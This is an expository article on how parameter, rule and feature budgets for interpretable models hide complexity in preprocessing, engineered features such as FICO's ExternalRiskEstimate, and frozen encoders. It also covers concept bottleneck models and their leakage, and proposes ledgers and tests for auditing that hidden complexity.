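# Hidden complexity in models kept small to be interpretable

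## What a size budget is for and what it leaves out

A size budget is a limit on some count, such as parameters, layers, rules or features, that a machine-learning model must meet before people accept it as small or interpretable. Such limits are common where someone has to answer for a model's output. A doctor who defends a risk score, or an auditor who checks a lending rule, needs to read the model itself as well as its test results. A person can read ten rules in a few minutes but not ten million weights, so a limit on the number of rules should keep the model readable.

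A size budget limits only the counted part of a system. Most systems also depend on fixed components, which the budget leaves out because nobody trained them for the task at hand. These may include code that cleans and transforms the data, or a network that turns images into numbers and was trained by another team for another purpose. Designers can keep to a budget in good faith and still leave most of the difficult work to fixed components, often for sound engineering reasons. People who set the budget in order to understand the system then understand less of it than the count suggests.

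### Simulatability and decomposability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that papers often called models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished several meanings. Size budgets are relevant to two of them. Simulatability is the degree to which a person can start from the input and the parameters and do every calculation up to the prediction by hand in reasonable time. Decomposability is the degree to which each input, parameter and step has its own meaning, as when a tree node picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.

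A size cap is mainly meant to keep a model simulatable, which means that a person can work through its calculations in a reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement spans only several orders of magnitude. A model's total size can also be much larger than the number of steps needed for one prediction. A full binary decision tree of depth ten contains 1,023 tests, but each case passes through only ten. Those ten are enough for a clerk explaining one decision, while a regulator approving the whole policy needs all 1,023. Lipton argues that no family of models is inherently interpretable, since an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with a great many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

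Decomposability requires that the inputs themselves make sense, and Lipton notes that this disqualifies some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work on the data as measured or something close to it. The linear model's weights are then easy to list, but each one multiplies a quantity that may mean little to anyone, while the deep network starts from quantities people recognise. Such a linear model may therefore be no easier to interpret than a deep network.

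The argument has limits. Even when a deep network's inputs are recognisable, its hidden units usually have no clear meaning, so the network fails decomposability too. Linear models also keep the advantage of what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, meaning one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Still, it is hard to judge how interpretable a linear model is without looking at its features.

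Experience in the field supports this. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a child-welfare service where screeners saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse. The score came from a lasso regression, a linear model whose training pushes many weights to zero. The model had more than 400 features, which people had made by hand and worded in ordinary language. In user studies, confusion and distrust came mostly from the features and less from the type of model or explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE".

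Lipton's categories are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to sort the methods in a benchmark of 216 datasets, classing decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. A particular linear model is decomposable, however, only if its features have meanings.

### What the usual budgets stand in for

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, give a reason why counting a model's parts should indicate how easy it is to understand. People read models piece by piece, taking a linear model coefficient by coefficient and a tree node by node from the root. The paper defines a model's complexity as the smallest number of such steps needed to build it from an empty model. This is the number of nonzero coefficients for a linear model and the number of splits for a tree, both of which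 practitioners already used.

| Budget on | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Parameters | How many fitted numbers a reader has to account for |
| Layers | How many steps follow one another between input and answer |
| Tree nodes, tree depth | How many tests a reader meets in the whole tree (nodes) or for one case (depth) |
| Rules | How many separate grounds for a decision a reader has to keep in mind |
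| Features | How many facts about a case a reader has to look up and understand |
| Circuit edges | How many connections an analyst has to trace in a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections that is enough to produce one behaviour |

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists several of these counts as standard measures. For trees, *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) gives node count, maximum depth and number of features as the limits that keep a tree readable.

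All these counts treat every unit as equal. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two small trees that classify iris flowers. Both have depth two, three splits and two misclassified flowers, but one tree's first split leaves many errors, while the other's is already fairly accurate. A botanist would find the second tree easier to follow. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related problem with depth in 80 models, each built to follow a known decision-tree rule of depth one to four. Rules of the same depth differed in how well a single-field rule could imitate them, so depth did not fully control for complexity.

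The units that a size budget counts can also become more complex. In the trees of *Literati* (2026), each node applies a shape function, a curve over one feature, instead of the usual single cut-off. One such node can replace several repeated splits, so the tree shrinks. *Literati* argues that a reader can still trace a decision by hand, by plotting each curve and reading values off it. That seems fair for a smooth curve but less so for a jagged one, and both give the same node count. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, caps the number of explanation components. The resulting classifiers come within 1.4 points of tuned tree ensembles on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components. But a component may be a pattern that joins several conditions, or a product of two features.

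Bertsimas and colleagues let the modeller decide what counts as a step, which is where a size budget is weakest. If applying a neural network can count as one step, a system with a billion weights has a complexity of one.

Even a count that covers everything doesn't guarantee that people can understand the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) trained tiny networks on simple tasks and released them as test cases. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one that its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they don't fully understand another with 432 parameters, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. Yet that network is close to simulatable, since a patient person could do its roughly 2,900 multiplications by hand in a few days. ARC's standard for understanding is strict, requiring a deduction of the network's accuracy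 from its weights, and a less demanding reader might be satisfied sooner. The work also gives a reason to cap the number of layers separately. For the smallest networks, the researchers could check each region of input on which the network is linear, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

### The circle and the component ledger

A linear model on x and y cannot separate points inside a circle around the origin from points outside it. Its score at the midpoint of two points is the average of its scores at those points, so if it classifies two outside points whose midpoint is the origin correctly, it must classify the origin as outside too. If the model is given s = x² + y² instead, a single threshold is enough, because a point is inside exactly when s is below the squared radius.

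Chalmers' *Nonlinear classification toy example*, a teaching notebook, gives a similar example with real output. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, gets 53% of the test points right from the two coordinates, worse than a dummy baseline. It does better when x² + y² is added as a feature. Chalmers notes that the pipeline as a whole is then no longer linear, because it includes the transformation.

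The size count leaves out the two multiplications and one addition that compute s = x² + y², a calculation no linear model on x and y can do. The designer also had to know that the boundary was a circle and where its centre was. For the same task, the count rises as the designer supplies less of this knowledge. If the designer knows the shape but not the centre (a, b), a linear model on x, y and s still works, because the squared distance to the centre is s − 2ax − 2by + a² + b². But training then has to find two weights and a threshold, three numbers instead of one. A designer who knows neither could grow a decision tree on raw x and y, but it would need many straight cuts to approximate the circle.

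A component ledger keeps track of this. It lists everything between raw input and final answer, with the size of each item and whether the budget counts it. For the circle, under a budget of one fitted parameter, it looks like this:

| Item | Size | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input, x and y | 2 measured numbers | No |
| Choice of the origin as centre | 2 constants, both zero | No |
| Feature x² + y² | 2 multiplications, 1 addition | No |
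| Threshold on the feature | 1 fitted number, 1 comparison | Yes |

The uncounted rows do no harm here, because a schoolchild can square two numbers and the feature has a plain meaning, the squared distance from the centre. The whole system is simulatable and decomposable. But if the third row held a frozen image network with a hundred million weights, the last row would still be one fitted number under a budget of one. Which rows can properly go uncounted is a separate judgement that depends on what the budget is for.

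Published systems show the same shift on a larger scale. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes game-playing agents in which a few readable rules pick a skill and a neural network carries it out. In the submarine game Seaquest, an earlier rule-based agent, NUDGE, needs 16 rules with 46 conditions and about 23.6 checks per decision. The new agent's symbolic policy has 4 rules, 4 conditions and 3 checks per decision. NUDGE's rules choose individual moves and shots, while the new rules choose between fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing, and leave steering and aiming to the networks. A ledger would need a row for those networks and another for recognising objects on the screen, since the experiments give the agent objects that are already identified.

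Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that their complexity metrics cover only the symbolic layer. They claim to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill is trained to achieve, but not how the agent executes it. The four rules explain the selection well, but someone who wants to know why the submarine just turned left would have to look inside a network.

Work can leave the counted part by several routes, and the circle gives an example of each:

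- **Preprocessing** can compute x² + y² in advance.
- **A frozen network**, which someone trained earlier and no longer changes, can supply a number close to the distance.
- **A designed operation** inside the model can return the distance directly.
- **A very precise number** can hold the answers. Divide the plane into a 100-by-100 grid, and the 10,000 yes-or-no labels fit into the binary digits of one constant, if its precision (the number of bits that store it) is high enough.
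- **A lookup table**, a store that returns a saved value for each key, can hold the same 10,000 labels.
- **Repeated computation** can stand in for a larger model. For a whole number x, adding up the first x odd numbers gives x², so one small addition step, run often enough, replaces the multiplication.

Depending on the rules of the count, any of these can register as a model with one parameter or none.

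### Three purposes of a budget

People limit a model's size so that a person can understand it, so that it generalises (predicts well on data it has not seen), or so that it runs on cheap hardware. They often use one number for all three purposes, though a component of the model can matter a great deal for one and not at all for another.

The worry behind caps for generalisation is that a model with many parameters will memorise its training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity and works with compressed size instead. One of its bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

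R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (K(h|A) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here R(h) is the expected error of the trained model h, R̂(h) is its error on the n training examples, and Δ is the range of the error measure. K(h|A) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h given the architecture A. This is a description length, the number of bits needed to write something down completely in a stated language. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so in practice people use the size C of a stored copy of h, plus a small correction of 2 ln C.

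Everything that the designers fixed before they saw the data goes into A and adds nothing to the bound. For the circle with 1,000 training points, a threshold stored in 32 bits and δ = 0.05, the bound limits the error on new data to about 13 percentage points above the training error. If training also has to find the centre, the model needs three 32-bit numbers and the limit rises to about 20 points. The feature x² + y² adds nothing, as long as the designer chose it without looking at the points. A frozen network with a hundred million weights also adds nothing if it wasn't trained on those points, but a person who wants to understand the system still has to make sense of its weights. A cap on the number of parameters can even make generalisation worse because, as the same paper reports, larger networks can take less memory to store after training than smaller ones.

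The measures that matter for hardware are memory, the number of operations and speed. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that these can rank models differently from the parameter count and from one another. A model that reuses the same weights at every layer has few parameters but does as much computation as a model of the same shape with separate weights. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through a few of its many sub-networks, has a very large number of parameters but does a modest amount of computation.

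Product names now include parameter counts chosen for a specific purpose. Google DeepMind lists the smallest model in its Gemma 4 family at 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with embeddings. The difference comes from large tables, used only for quick lookups, that give each layer its own small set of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). For an earlier generation, the effective count was tied to memory. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* reports that models with 5 and 8 billion raw parameters run in about as much memory as traditional models with 2 and 4 billion. A phone maker can reasonably use the effective count, but for someone who wants to know what the Gemma 4 model has stored about each word, that count omits 2.8 billion numbers, more than half of the total.

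## Checking preprocessing and engineered features

Preprocessing covers everything that happens to the data before they reach the counted part of a system. Some of it is housekeeping, such as converting units. Some of it creates engineered features, which are new quantities that a designer computes from the measured ones. These can do most of the work, as x² + y² did for the circle. An auditor can find out how much they do in three steps:

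1. Fix the raw input. Write down the measurements that the system starts from, such as pixels, pen positions or entries in a credit file.
2. Trace every feature back to it. Find the formula or code that produces each feature, then do the same for that formula's own inputs, until only raw input is left.
3. Price each transformation. Record the operations, constants and stored data it needs, and whether anyone fitted them to the labels (the known answers in the training data). If no formula is available, the price is unknown, and the ledger should not show it as zero.

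What an audit finds depends largely on what the auditor treats as raw input. An auditor who accepts the columns of a published dataset as raw will find nothing to trace, however those columns were produced. When a decision affects a person, it seems better to start from records that person could check and dispute.

### The FICO credit data

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), a credit-scoring company, released a dataset for a public challenge in explainable machine learning. It describes about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit (borrowing secured on a house). Each application has 23 features from anonymised credit-bureau data and a label for whether the borrower was ever at least 90 days late with a payment over a two-year period.

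Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, present an algorithm that produces risk scores, short lists of yes-or-no conditions with whole-number points. Such a score often fits on an index card. One of their scores for the FICO data has five lines:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Time since last credit inquiry is missing (coded −8 or lower) | −4 |
| Months since last credit inquiry, ignoring the past 7 days, are 0 or fewer | +2 |
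| 12 or fewer satisfactory trades (credit accounts) | +2 |
| ExternalRiskEstimate is 70 or lower | +3 |
| ExternalRiskEstimate is 79 or lower | +3 |

A missing inquiry date meets the first two conditions, so it subtracts two points overall. Totals range from −2, a 6.7% risk of default, to 10, an 86.8% risk. ExternalRiskEstimate accounts for six of the twelve points in that range. For an applicant with a recent inquiry and more than 12 satisfactory accounts, the predicted risk is 24.4% if the estimate is 80 or higher, 50.0% if it is between 71 and 79, and 75.5% if it is 70 or lower. ExternalRiskEstimate appears in two lines of the three-line version, two of the seven-line version and three of the ten-line version.

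FICO's documentation, as Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) quote it in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, defines ExternalRiskEstimate as a "consolidated version of risk markers". Elsewhere they describe it as a risk estimate from an external source. The definition names no markers and gives no weights or formula, so a reader cannot recompute the number. A ledger for the five-line score, with the credit file as raw input, looks like this:

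| Item | Size | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last inquiry | 1 subtraction of dates | No |
| Number of satisfactory trades | 1 count, given a definition of "satisfactory" | No |
| ExternalRiskEstimate | Unknown | No |
| Five conditions with their points | 5 cut-points, 5 whole numbers | Yes |
| Conversion of the total into a risk | 2 fitted numbers | No |

Everything in the ledger except the third row is small enough to check by hand. That row could be a weighted sum of a few facts or the output of a large model, and the count would be five lines either way.

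ExternalRiskEstimate also appears in a larger model, which won a recognition award in FICO's challenge. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) first described the model in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. It sorts the 23 features into 10 subscales of one to four features each. Every subscale is a small model that gives its own probability of default, and a second layer adds up the weighted probabilities and converts the sum into a final risk. ExternalRiskEstimate has a subscale to itself, which assigns 1.799 points to values of 63 or lower and −1.094 points to values of 81 or higher. An online tool displays every calculation from the feature values to the final risk, but it doesn't show how someone else computed the value of ExternalRiskEstimate.

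Chen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that "each of the 23 features is itself interpretable", and they had reasons for thinking so. FICO supplied the features in anonymised form, so the modellers could not rebuild the estimate from its ingredients. Most of the other features are plain facts, such as the months since the oldest account opened. The model's predicted risk also never rises as the estimate rises, so the direction of its effect is clear. The estimate is not always the main contributor to a prediction. In a demonstration case with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the subscales that contribute most are missed payments and length of credit history. The competing methods in their tests had the same 23 features, so their finding that a readable model matches opaque ones on these data is not in doubt.

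ExternalRiskEstimate appears, from its name and definition, to be a prediction of nearly the same thing that the model predicts. That makes it different from a cholesterol reading, which doctors use without being able to do the chemistry, but which measures a substance. The model therefore seems to pass on, in part, another model's prediction. This weakens the broader suggestion in both papers that credit-risk assessment may not need black boxes, because the feature may itself come from one. In the 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues object to proprietary credit scores because applicants can't see how the variables produce them. The same objection applies to this feature as long as its formula is unavailable.

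### Where the cut-points come from

A transformation can be fully transparent and still account for much of a model's accuracy. Before training their two-layer additive model, Chen and colleagues split each feature separately into intervals, repeatedly picking the cut-point most informative about who defaulted, much as a decision tree would. The intervals then become yes-or-no inputs. Ordinary logistic regression reaches an AUC of 0.771 on the original features and 0.801 on the yes-or-no inputs, and the two-layer model reaches 0.806. The change of inputs therefore accounts for 0.030 of the 0.035 total gain. Accuracy and AUC rose for all 13 kinds of classifier that the paper tested with both sets of inputs. Some of the gain may be due to better handling of missing values, which the original data code as −7, −8 and −9.

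Chen and colleagues treat this conversion as part of their model, which is the right way to report it. A budget stated as 23 features or 10 subscales would omit the cut-points. The labels determined the cut-points, so a ledger should list them with the other fitted numbers.

Designers can also take cut-points from a much larger model. RuleFit, an established method that Krishnamoorthy uses as a baseline, first grows an auxiliary ensemble of decision trees. It turns their branches into rules and fits a sparse linear model over the rules and the original features. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, the final models kept 131 terms on average, but tuning took 126 seconds, mostly because of the auxiliary trees, compared with 7 seconds for the fastest method. A designer could also train a large boosted ensemble, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, collect its thresholds and use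 them in a five-line score.

Cut-points borrowed from an ensemble do little harm to a person reading the final model. The ensemble is not needed after training, and a rule such as "12 or fewer accounts" is complete without it. The reader only loses the reason the cut falls at 12 rather than 15.

They matter more when the budget is supposed to ensure that the model generalises. Krishnamoorthy gives an error bound with a term for selecting B components from N candidates:

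√( ln(2 · C(N, B) / δ) / 2n )

Here C(N, B) is the number of ways to choose B items from N, and n and δ are as in the earlier bound for compressed models. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, five conditions fixed in advance contribute about 1.4 percentage points. Five conditions selected from 1,000 candidates contribute about 4.1 points, although the finished score looks the same in both cases. The second figure assumes that the list of candidates was fixed in advance. If an ensemble trained on the same labels supplied the list, the true contribution is higher, and this formula doesn't give it.

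The FICO data also show that a dataset's name doesn't fully identify the raw input. XGBoost, a standard boosted ensemble, reaches an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Krishnamoorthy reports 0.92 for the same method on FICO data with 23 features and nearly the same number of rows. Tuning seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the data were probably prepared differently. An auditor comparing small models across the two papers would first need both preprocessing scripts.

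### Game objects instead of pixels

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained small policies to imitate large neural networks. They then rewrote the policies as plain sequential code and measured how long each took to choose an action and its size in bytes. Time stands in for the effort of working through one decision, and size for the effort of reading the whole policy.

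For simple control tasks this leaves little out. One linear policy for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, consists of nine numbers. It computes a total for each of three actions from the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the highest total. The simulator supplies position and velocity directly, so the policy needs no preprocessing.

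Atari games are different because their raw input is the screen. A frame has 160 by 210 pixels with three colour values each, or about 100,000 numbers. Kohler and colleagues used an object-centric version of the games, in which the policy receives a description of the objects on the screen. As with the Seaquest agent, an extractor has to identify the objects first. The time and byte measurements cover only the policy, not the extractor.

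A program that reads object positions from the emulated console's memory can be short and fast, but someone has to find the right memory cells for each game, and the method works only in an emulator. A program that works from the picture needs hand-written rules about colours and shapes, or a trained detector that may be far larger than the policy. The ledger needs to record the type and size of the program used.

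Whether the extractor should count against the budget depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why the agent moved left can reasonably start from the positions of the ball and the paddle, and can check them against the screen. An engineer putting the agent on a device that has only a camera has to include the extractor. Claims about which kind of policy works best also depend on the extractor. Decision trees tended to outperform the other policy types on these games. A tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, which suits the height of a ball much better than the colour of one pixel, so the ranking might not hold with raw pixels.

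### Budgets for each family of features

A model can also be larger than its budget suggests when the budget applies separately to several kinds of feature. The complexity-budgeted tabular model that Krishnamoorthy published in July 2026 has one size setting, K, and three families of components: mined patterns (combinations of conditions), original features, and interaction operators that combine two features. By default, each family may keep up to K components, so a model with K = 200 can have as many as 600.

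The paper acknowledges this and offers a strict mode in which K limits the total. Strict mode first ranks the components within each family by a measure suited to that family, such as correlation with the label for the operators. It then rescales the scores so that every family has the same mean and spread, ranks all the components together and keeps the top K. In tests on 40 datasets with K = 200, the default kept 235 components on average and strict mode kept 175. The AUC was only slightly lower in strict mode, at 0.901 compared with 0.903.

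Strict mode still counts each of the four operators (product, sum, difference and absolute difference) as one component. The sum and the difference add no power to a linear model that already contains both features, but they can lower its component count. For example, 0.3a + 0.3b has two components, while 0.3(a + b) has one and gives identical predictions. Counting the distinct original features as well as the components would remove that advantage.

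### Features that a clinician can check by eye

Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test*, took the features into account from the start. Doctors use the clock drawing test to screen for dementia and similar conditions. The person being tested draws a clock showing ten past eleven and then copies a printed one. The researchers used a pen that records its position every few milliseconds. They had 453 tests from people with cognitive disorders and 406 from healthy people.

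Pen data allow elaborate features, such as the eccentricity of an ellipse fitted to the clock face. The researchers also set aside a subset, the "Simplest Features", whose values a clinician can easily verify, such as whether a digit is present. When training the point scores, they penalized each feature used and added a further penalty for features built from other features, such as the total time for both clocks, which depends on the time for each.

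One resulting score for memory impairment has nine lines and an AUC of 0.78. A person who draws both clocks correctly gets 5 points for having all the digits in order, 5 for the hour hand, 1 for well-placed digits on the first clock and 4 for well-placed digits on the copy. The total is 15, and a total below 10 indicates impairment. If the minute hand points to the 10, an easy mistake when the requested time is ten past eleven, the person loses 6 points and falls to 9. A clinician can check each item by looking at the drawings.

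The system has a fixed component, an algorithm that first sorts the pen strokes into clock face, hands, digits and noise. But a person can see its mistakes and correct them by dragging strokes to the right place, so nobody has to understand how the algorithm works to check what it did.

The restriction on features has a cost, which the paper reports as AUC for three disorder groups and for all of them together:

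| Model | Simplest Features | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted method | 0.82–0.83 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Point score with at most 10 features | 0.74–0.78 | 0.81–0.83 |

The point score with access to all the features did about as well as the best unrestricted method using only the simple features. Elaborate features and an elaborate model were nearly interchangeable here, but a budget that counts only the lines of the score leaves out the complexity of the features. The estimates are rough, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.13 across the five test folds. Even the simplest point scores did slightly better than automated versions of the scoring systems clinicians already used, the best of which reached 0.70 to 0.73.

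### Three tests for an engineered feature

The most direct test is to retrain the model on the raw inputs used to compute a feature. If accuracy holds up, the model didn't need the feature. If accuracy falls, the tester can let the model grow until accuracy recovers. The added size estimates how much complexity the feature was hiding, in the same units as the limit on the model's size. This estimate can be too high, because training may find a clumsy substitute for the feature, such as a decision tree that approximates the circle with many straight cuts. For the Atari policies, the test means training the same kind of policy on pixels. For ExternalRiskEstimate, only someone who has the underlying markers can run the test.

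Removing the feature is easier, since it needs no access to the ingredients. The tester should retrain a small model and a large one without it, because a drop in the small model alone has two possible causes:

| Small model without the feature | Large model without the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About as accurate | About as accurate | The other features can replace it, so drop it |
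| Less accurate | About as accurate | The feature did computation that the small model cannot do |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | The feature carries information missing from the rest of the data |

Liu and colleagues note that the variables in the FICO data are highly correlated, so the first outcome is quite possible there. A related check is to predict ExternalRiskEstimate from the other 22 features. If a short formula does this well, it can replace the feature, though the model then grows by the length of the formula.

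The third test is to give users a case file and ask them to compute the feature. The choice of users matters, because a model can be clear to its engineers and to experts in the field but to no one else, as *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) argues. The paper also cites a study in which people tended to assume that the feature at the root of a decision tree was the most important one, which is not always correct. People can therefore feel that they understand a model when they don't, so the tester should compare their computed values with the true ones and not just ask whether the feature makes sense. A loan officer could probably explain what a low ExternalRiskEstimate means, but could not compute it from the applicant's file without the formula. An applicant whose estimate came out at 70 could not check whether it should have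 been 71, a difference worth three points in the five-line score.

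## Checking frozen pretrained features

An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called features. When an encoder is frozen, the designers of a new system leave its weights unchanged and train only a small model on top. ExternalRiskEstimate is hard to check because its formula is missing. A frozen encoder's formula is often public, but it has tens or hundreds of millions of weights.

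The simplest addition is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the outputs of the frozen network. An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of the features is enough to give the answer. However, the probe may have learned part of the task itself, so researchers also use control tasks and description-length probing. The probe's weights mean little to a reader because the features have no names.

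Concept bottleneck models are meant to supply the names. They first score human-named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predict the answer from those scores alone. For early versions, people labelled the concepts in the training images. Many recent versions get the list of concepts from a language model and the scores from a vision-language model, which represents pictures and phrases as vectors in the same space. The closer a picture's vector is to a phrase's vector, the higher the score.

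### The size of one system

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, tested models of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes such as cat and truck. Their encoder was CLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used vision-language model that turns each image into 512 numbers. In the standard, flat design, 60 concept scores feed directly into the ten classes. A budget on the final layer gives this ledger:

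| Item | Size | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | About 88 million weights | No |
| Text encoder, used once to turn the 60 phrases into vectors | About 63 million weights | No |
| Concept projection, the 60 stored vectors | 60 × 512 = 30,720 numbers | No |
| Final layer | 60 × 10 = 600 weights | Yes |

The final layer holds about 0.0007% of the numbers the system needs for a prediction. A person could work through its 600 multiplications in an afternoon. The image encoder does more than four billion multiplications for each picture, which would take a person over six centuries at one every five seconds. A stricter budget of five weights per class would cut the final layer from 600 weights to 50 and leave the encoder unchanged.

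The model can run without the text encoder once the vectors are stored. But people can't interpret a stored vector without knowing its source, as they can a cut-point borrowed from a tree ensemble. Its 512 numbers mean "pointed ears" only if the text and image encoders place that phrase near pictures of pointed ears.

### When the concept names drop out

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that many recent models compute the concept scores and the final answer with two linear steps in a row. Write f(x) for the d features of image x. The concept layer multiplies them by a matrix W_c with one row per concept, and the classifier multiplies the resulting scores by a second matrix, W_f. The output is

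W_f · W_c · f(x) = W · f(x), where W = W_f · W_c

The product W_f · W_c is a linear probe on f(x). The concept layer restricts the model only if some probes cannot be written as such a product. If W_c has d independent rows, where d is the number of features, then there is a matrix A for which A · W_c is the identity. The designer can then reproduce any probe W exactly by setting W_f = W · A. This calculation does not use the names of the concepts, so they need not matter. If W_c has fewer than d independent rows, the model can reach only probes that combine the available concept directions, and the choice of concepts may make some difference.

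To test this, Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with words unrelated to the images. One list had 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, and the other had nouns, verbs and adjectives from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. On ImageNet100, a set of photos in 100 classes, linear concept models still reached more than 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 91.30% for a probe placed directly on the image features. The model could "explain" a photo by its scores for "jurisprudentes" and "fifth". Anyone who has the training code can run the same test on another model, and it needs little compute because the encoder stays frozen.

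As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the concept layer. The scores become W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · f(x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so W₁ and W₂ can no longer be merged into one matrix. They train this layer to reproduce the scores that a vision-language model assigns to each concept. Accuracy on ImageNet100 then drops by roughly 25 points when random words replace the real concepts, and it varies more from one training run to the next.

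The non-linear step makes the concept list matter for accuracy because the list shapes the hidden layer during training, and training tends to discard information that doesn't help reproduce any of the scores. But the classifier still follows W₂ directly, so W_f and W₂ merge as before, and the system is a linear probe on the hidden layer ReLU(W₁ · f(x)). The list's effect on accuracy doesn't show that the score named "curved beak" responds to beaks. With random words, the model still classifies about 60% of images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing. Tapli and colleagues also train the classifier to imitate the direct probe, which raises accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, but they say that models trained this way still need checks for leakage.

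### Leakage through soft scores

Leakage is information in the concept scores beyond the concepts themselves, in particular information about the label. It can occur without linear collapse. Most models pass the classifier soft scores, such as 0.91, instead of a yes or no. Suppose two bird species both have red wings, and the "red wing" score is usually near 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. A classifier can then tell them apart with a cutoff of 0.94, although the concept is equally true of both. A reader who sees "red wing: 0.97" would not guess that the second decimal place decided the species.

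*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this to the training objective, which rewards a score for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, one score could encode the whole image. The paper proposes a penalty that pulls the scores of all images with the same true concept value towards the same number.

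Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a score contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, it contains more information about another concept than the true concept does. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the first kind for all the concepts together:

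I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the true concepts, ĉ the predicted scores, and H the uncertainty that remains about y. To estimate the leakage, an auditor trains one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then subtracts the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. If the first classifier always gives the correct class a probability of 1/8 and the second always gives it 1/2, their losses are 3 bits and 1 bit, and the estimated leakage is 2 bits. The estimate depends on the kind of classifier, and in small samples it was sometimes negative, although true leakage can't be. Makonnen and colleagues tested the method mainly on synthetic data. It also requires true concept labels, which are usually unavailable for models with machine-written concept lists.

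An audit of a standard benchmark suggests that leakage can be large. The CUB dataset contains 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with labels for features such as beak shape. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concept labels that a human annotator had given each photo. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while published concept models report more than 70%. A concept model could legitimately do somewhat better than 37.5%, because a single crowd worker labelled each photo, with errors, and a soft score can express how curved a beak is. But the gap is large, and the researchers traced much of it to species information that a score for, say, the beak had picked up from other parts of the photo. A probe given only the concept scores identified the species 72% of the time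 when the model's features could draw on most of the image, but 43% when every feature was limited to a small patch.

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes some leakage, but a network can still recognise the species first and then return its stored answers. This works because most CUB models learn from class-level labels, which give every photo of a species the same answers by majority vote. The network can therefore be right about every concept without examining the relevant body parts. The class-level labels match the per-photo labels in only about 82% of cases, so a concept accuracy far above 82% suggests that a model is recognising species. Even the models limited to small patches used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. A direct check is to cover the relevant body part and see whether the concept scores change. They barely changed in one popular type of model,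 which stores a vector as well as a score for each concept.

### Limits on the number of concepts

Since a long list of arbitrary concepts can reproduce any probe, an obvious response is to limit how many concepts a prediction may use. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, give this a mathematical basis. They take a concept layer of random numbers that nobody has trained and ask how closely a linear classifier on top of it can match a given probe on the d features. With k random concepts, the expected squared error E(k) satisfies

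E(k) ≤ λ · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

where w holds the probe's weights and λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as concepts are added and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as features. It concerns the probe's exact output, and picking the right class takes much less. With 512 features and 64 concepts, the bound has fallen by only an eighth, yet in Wang and Paschke's tests 64 random dictionary phrases were enough for 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

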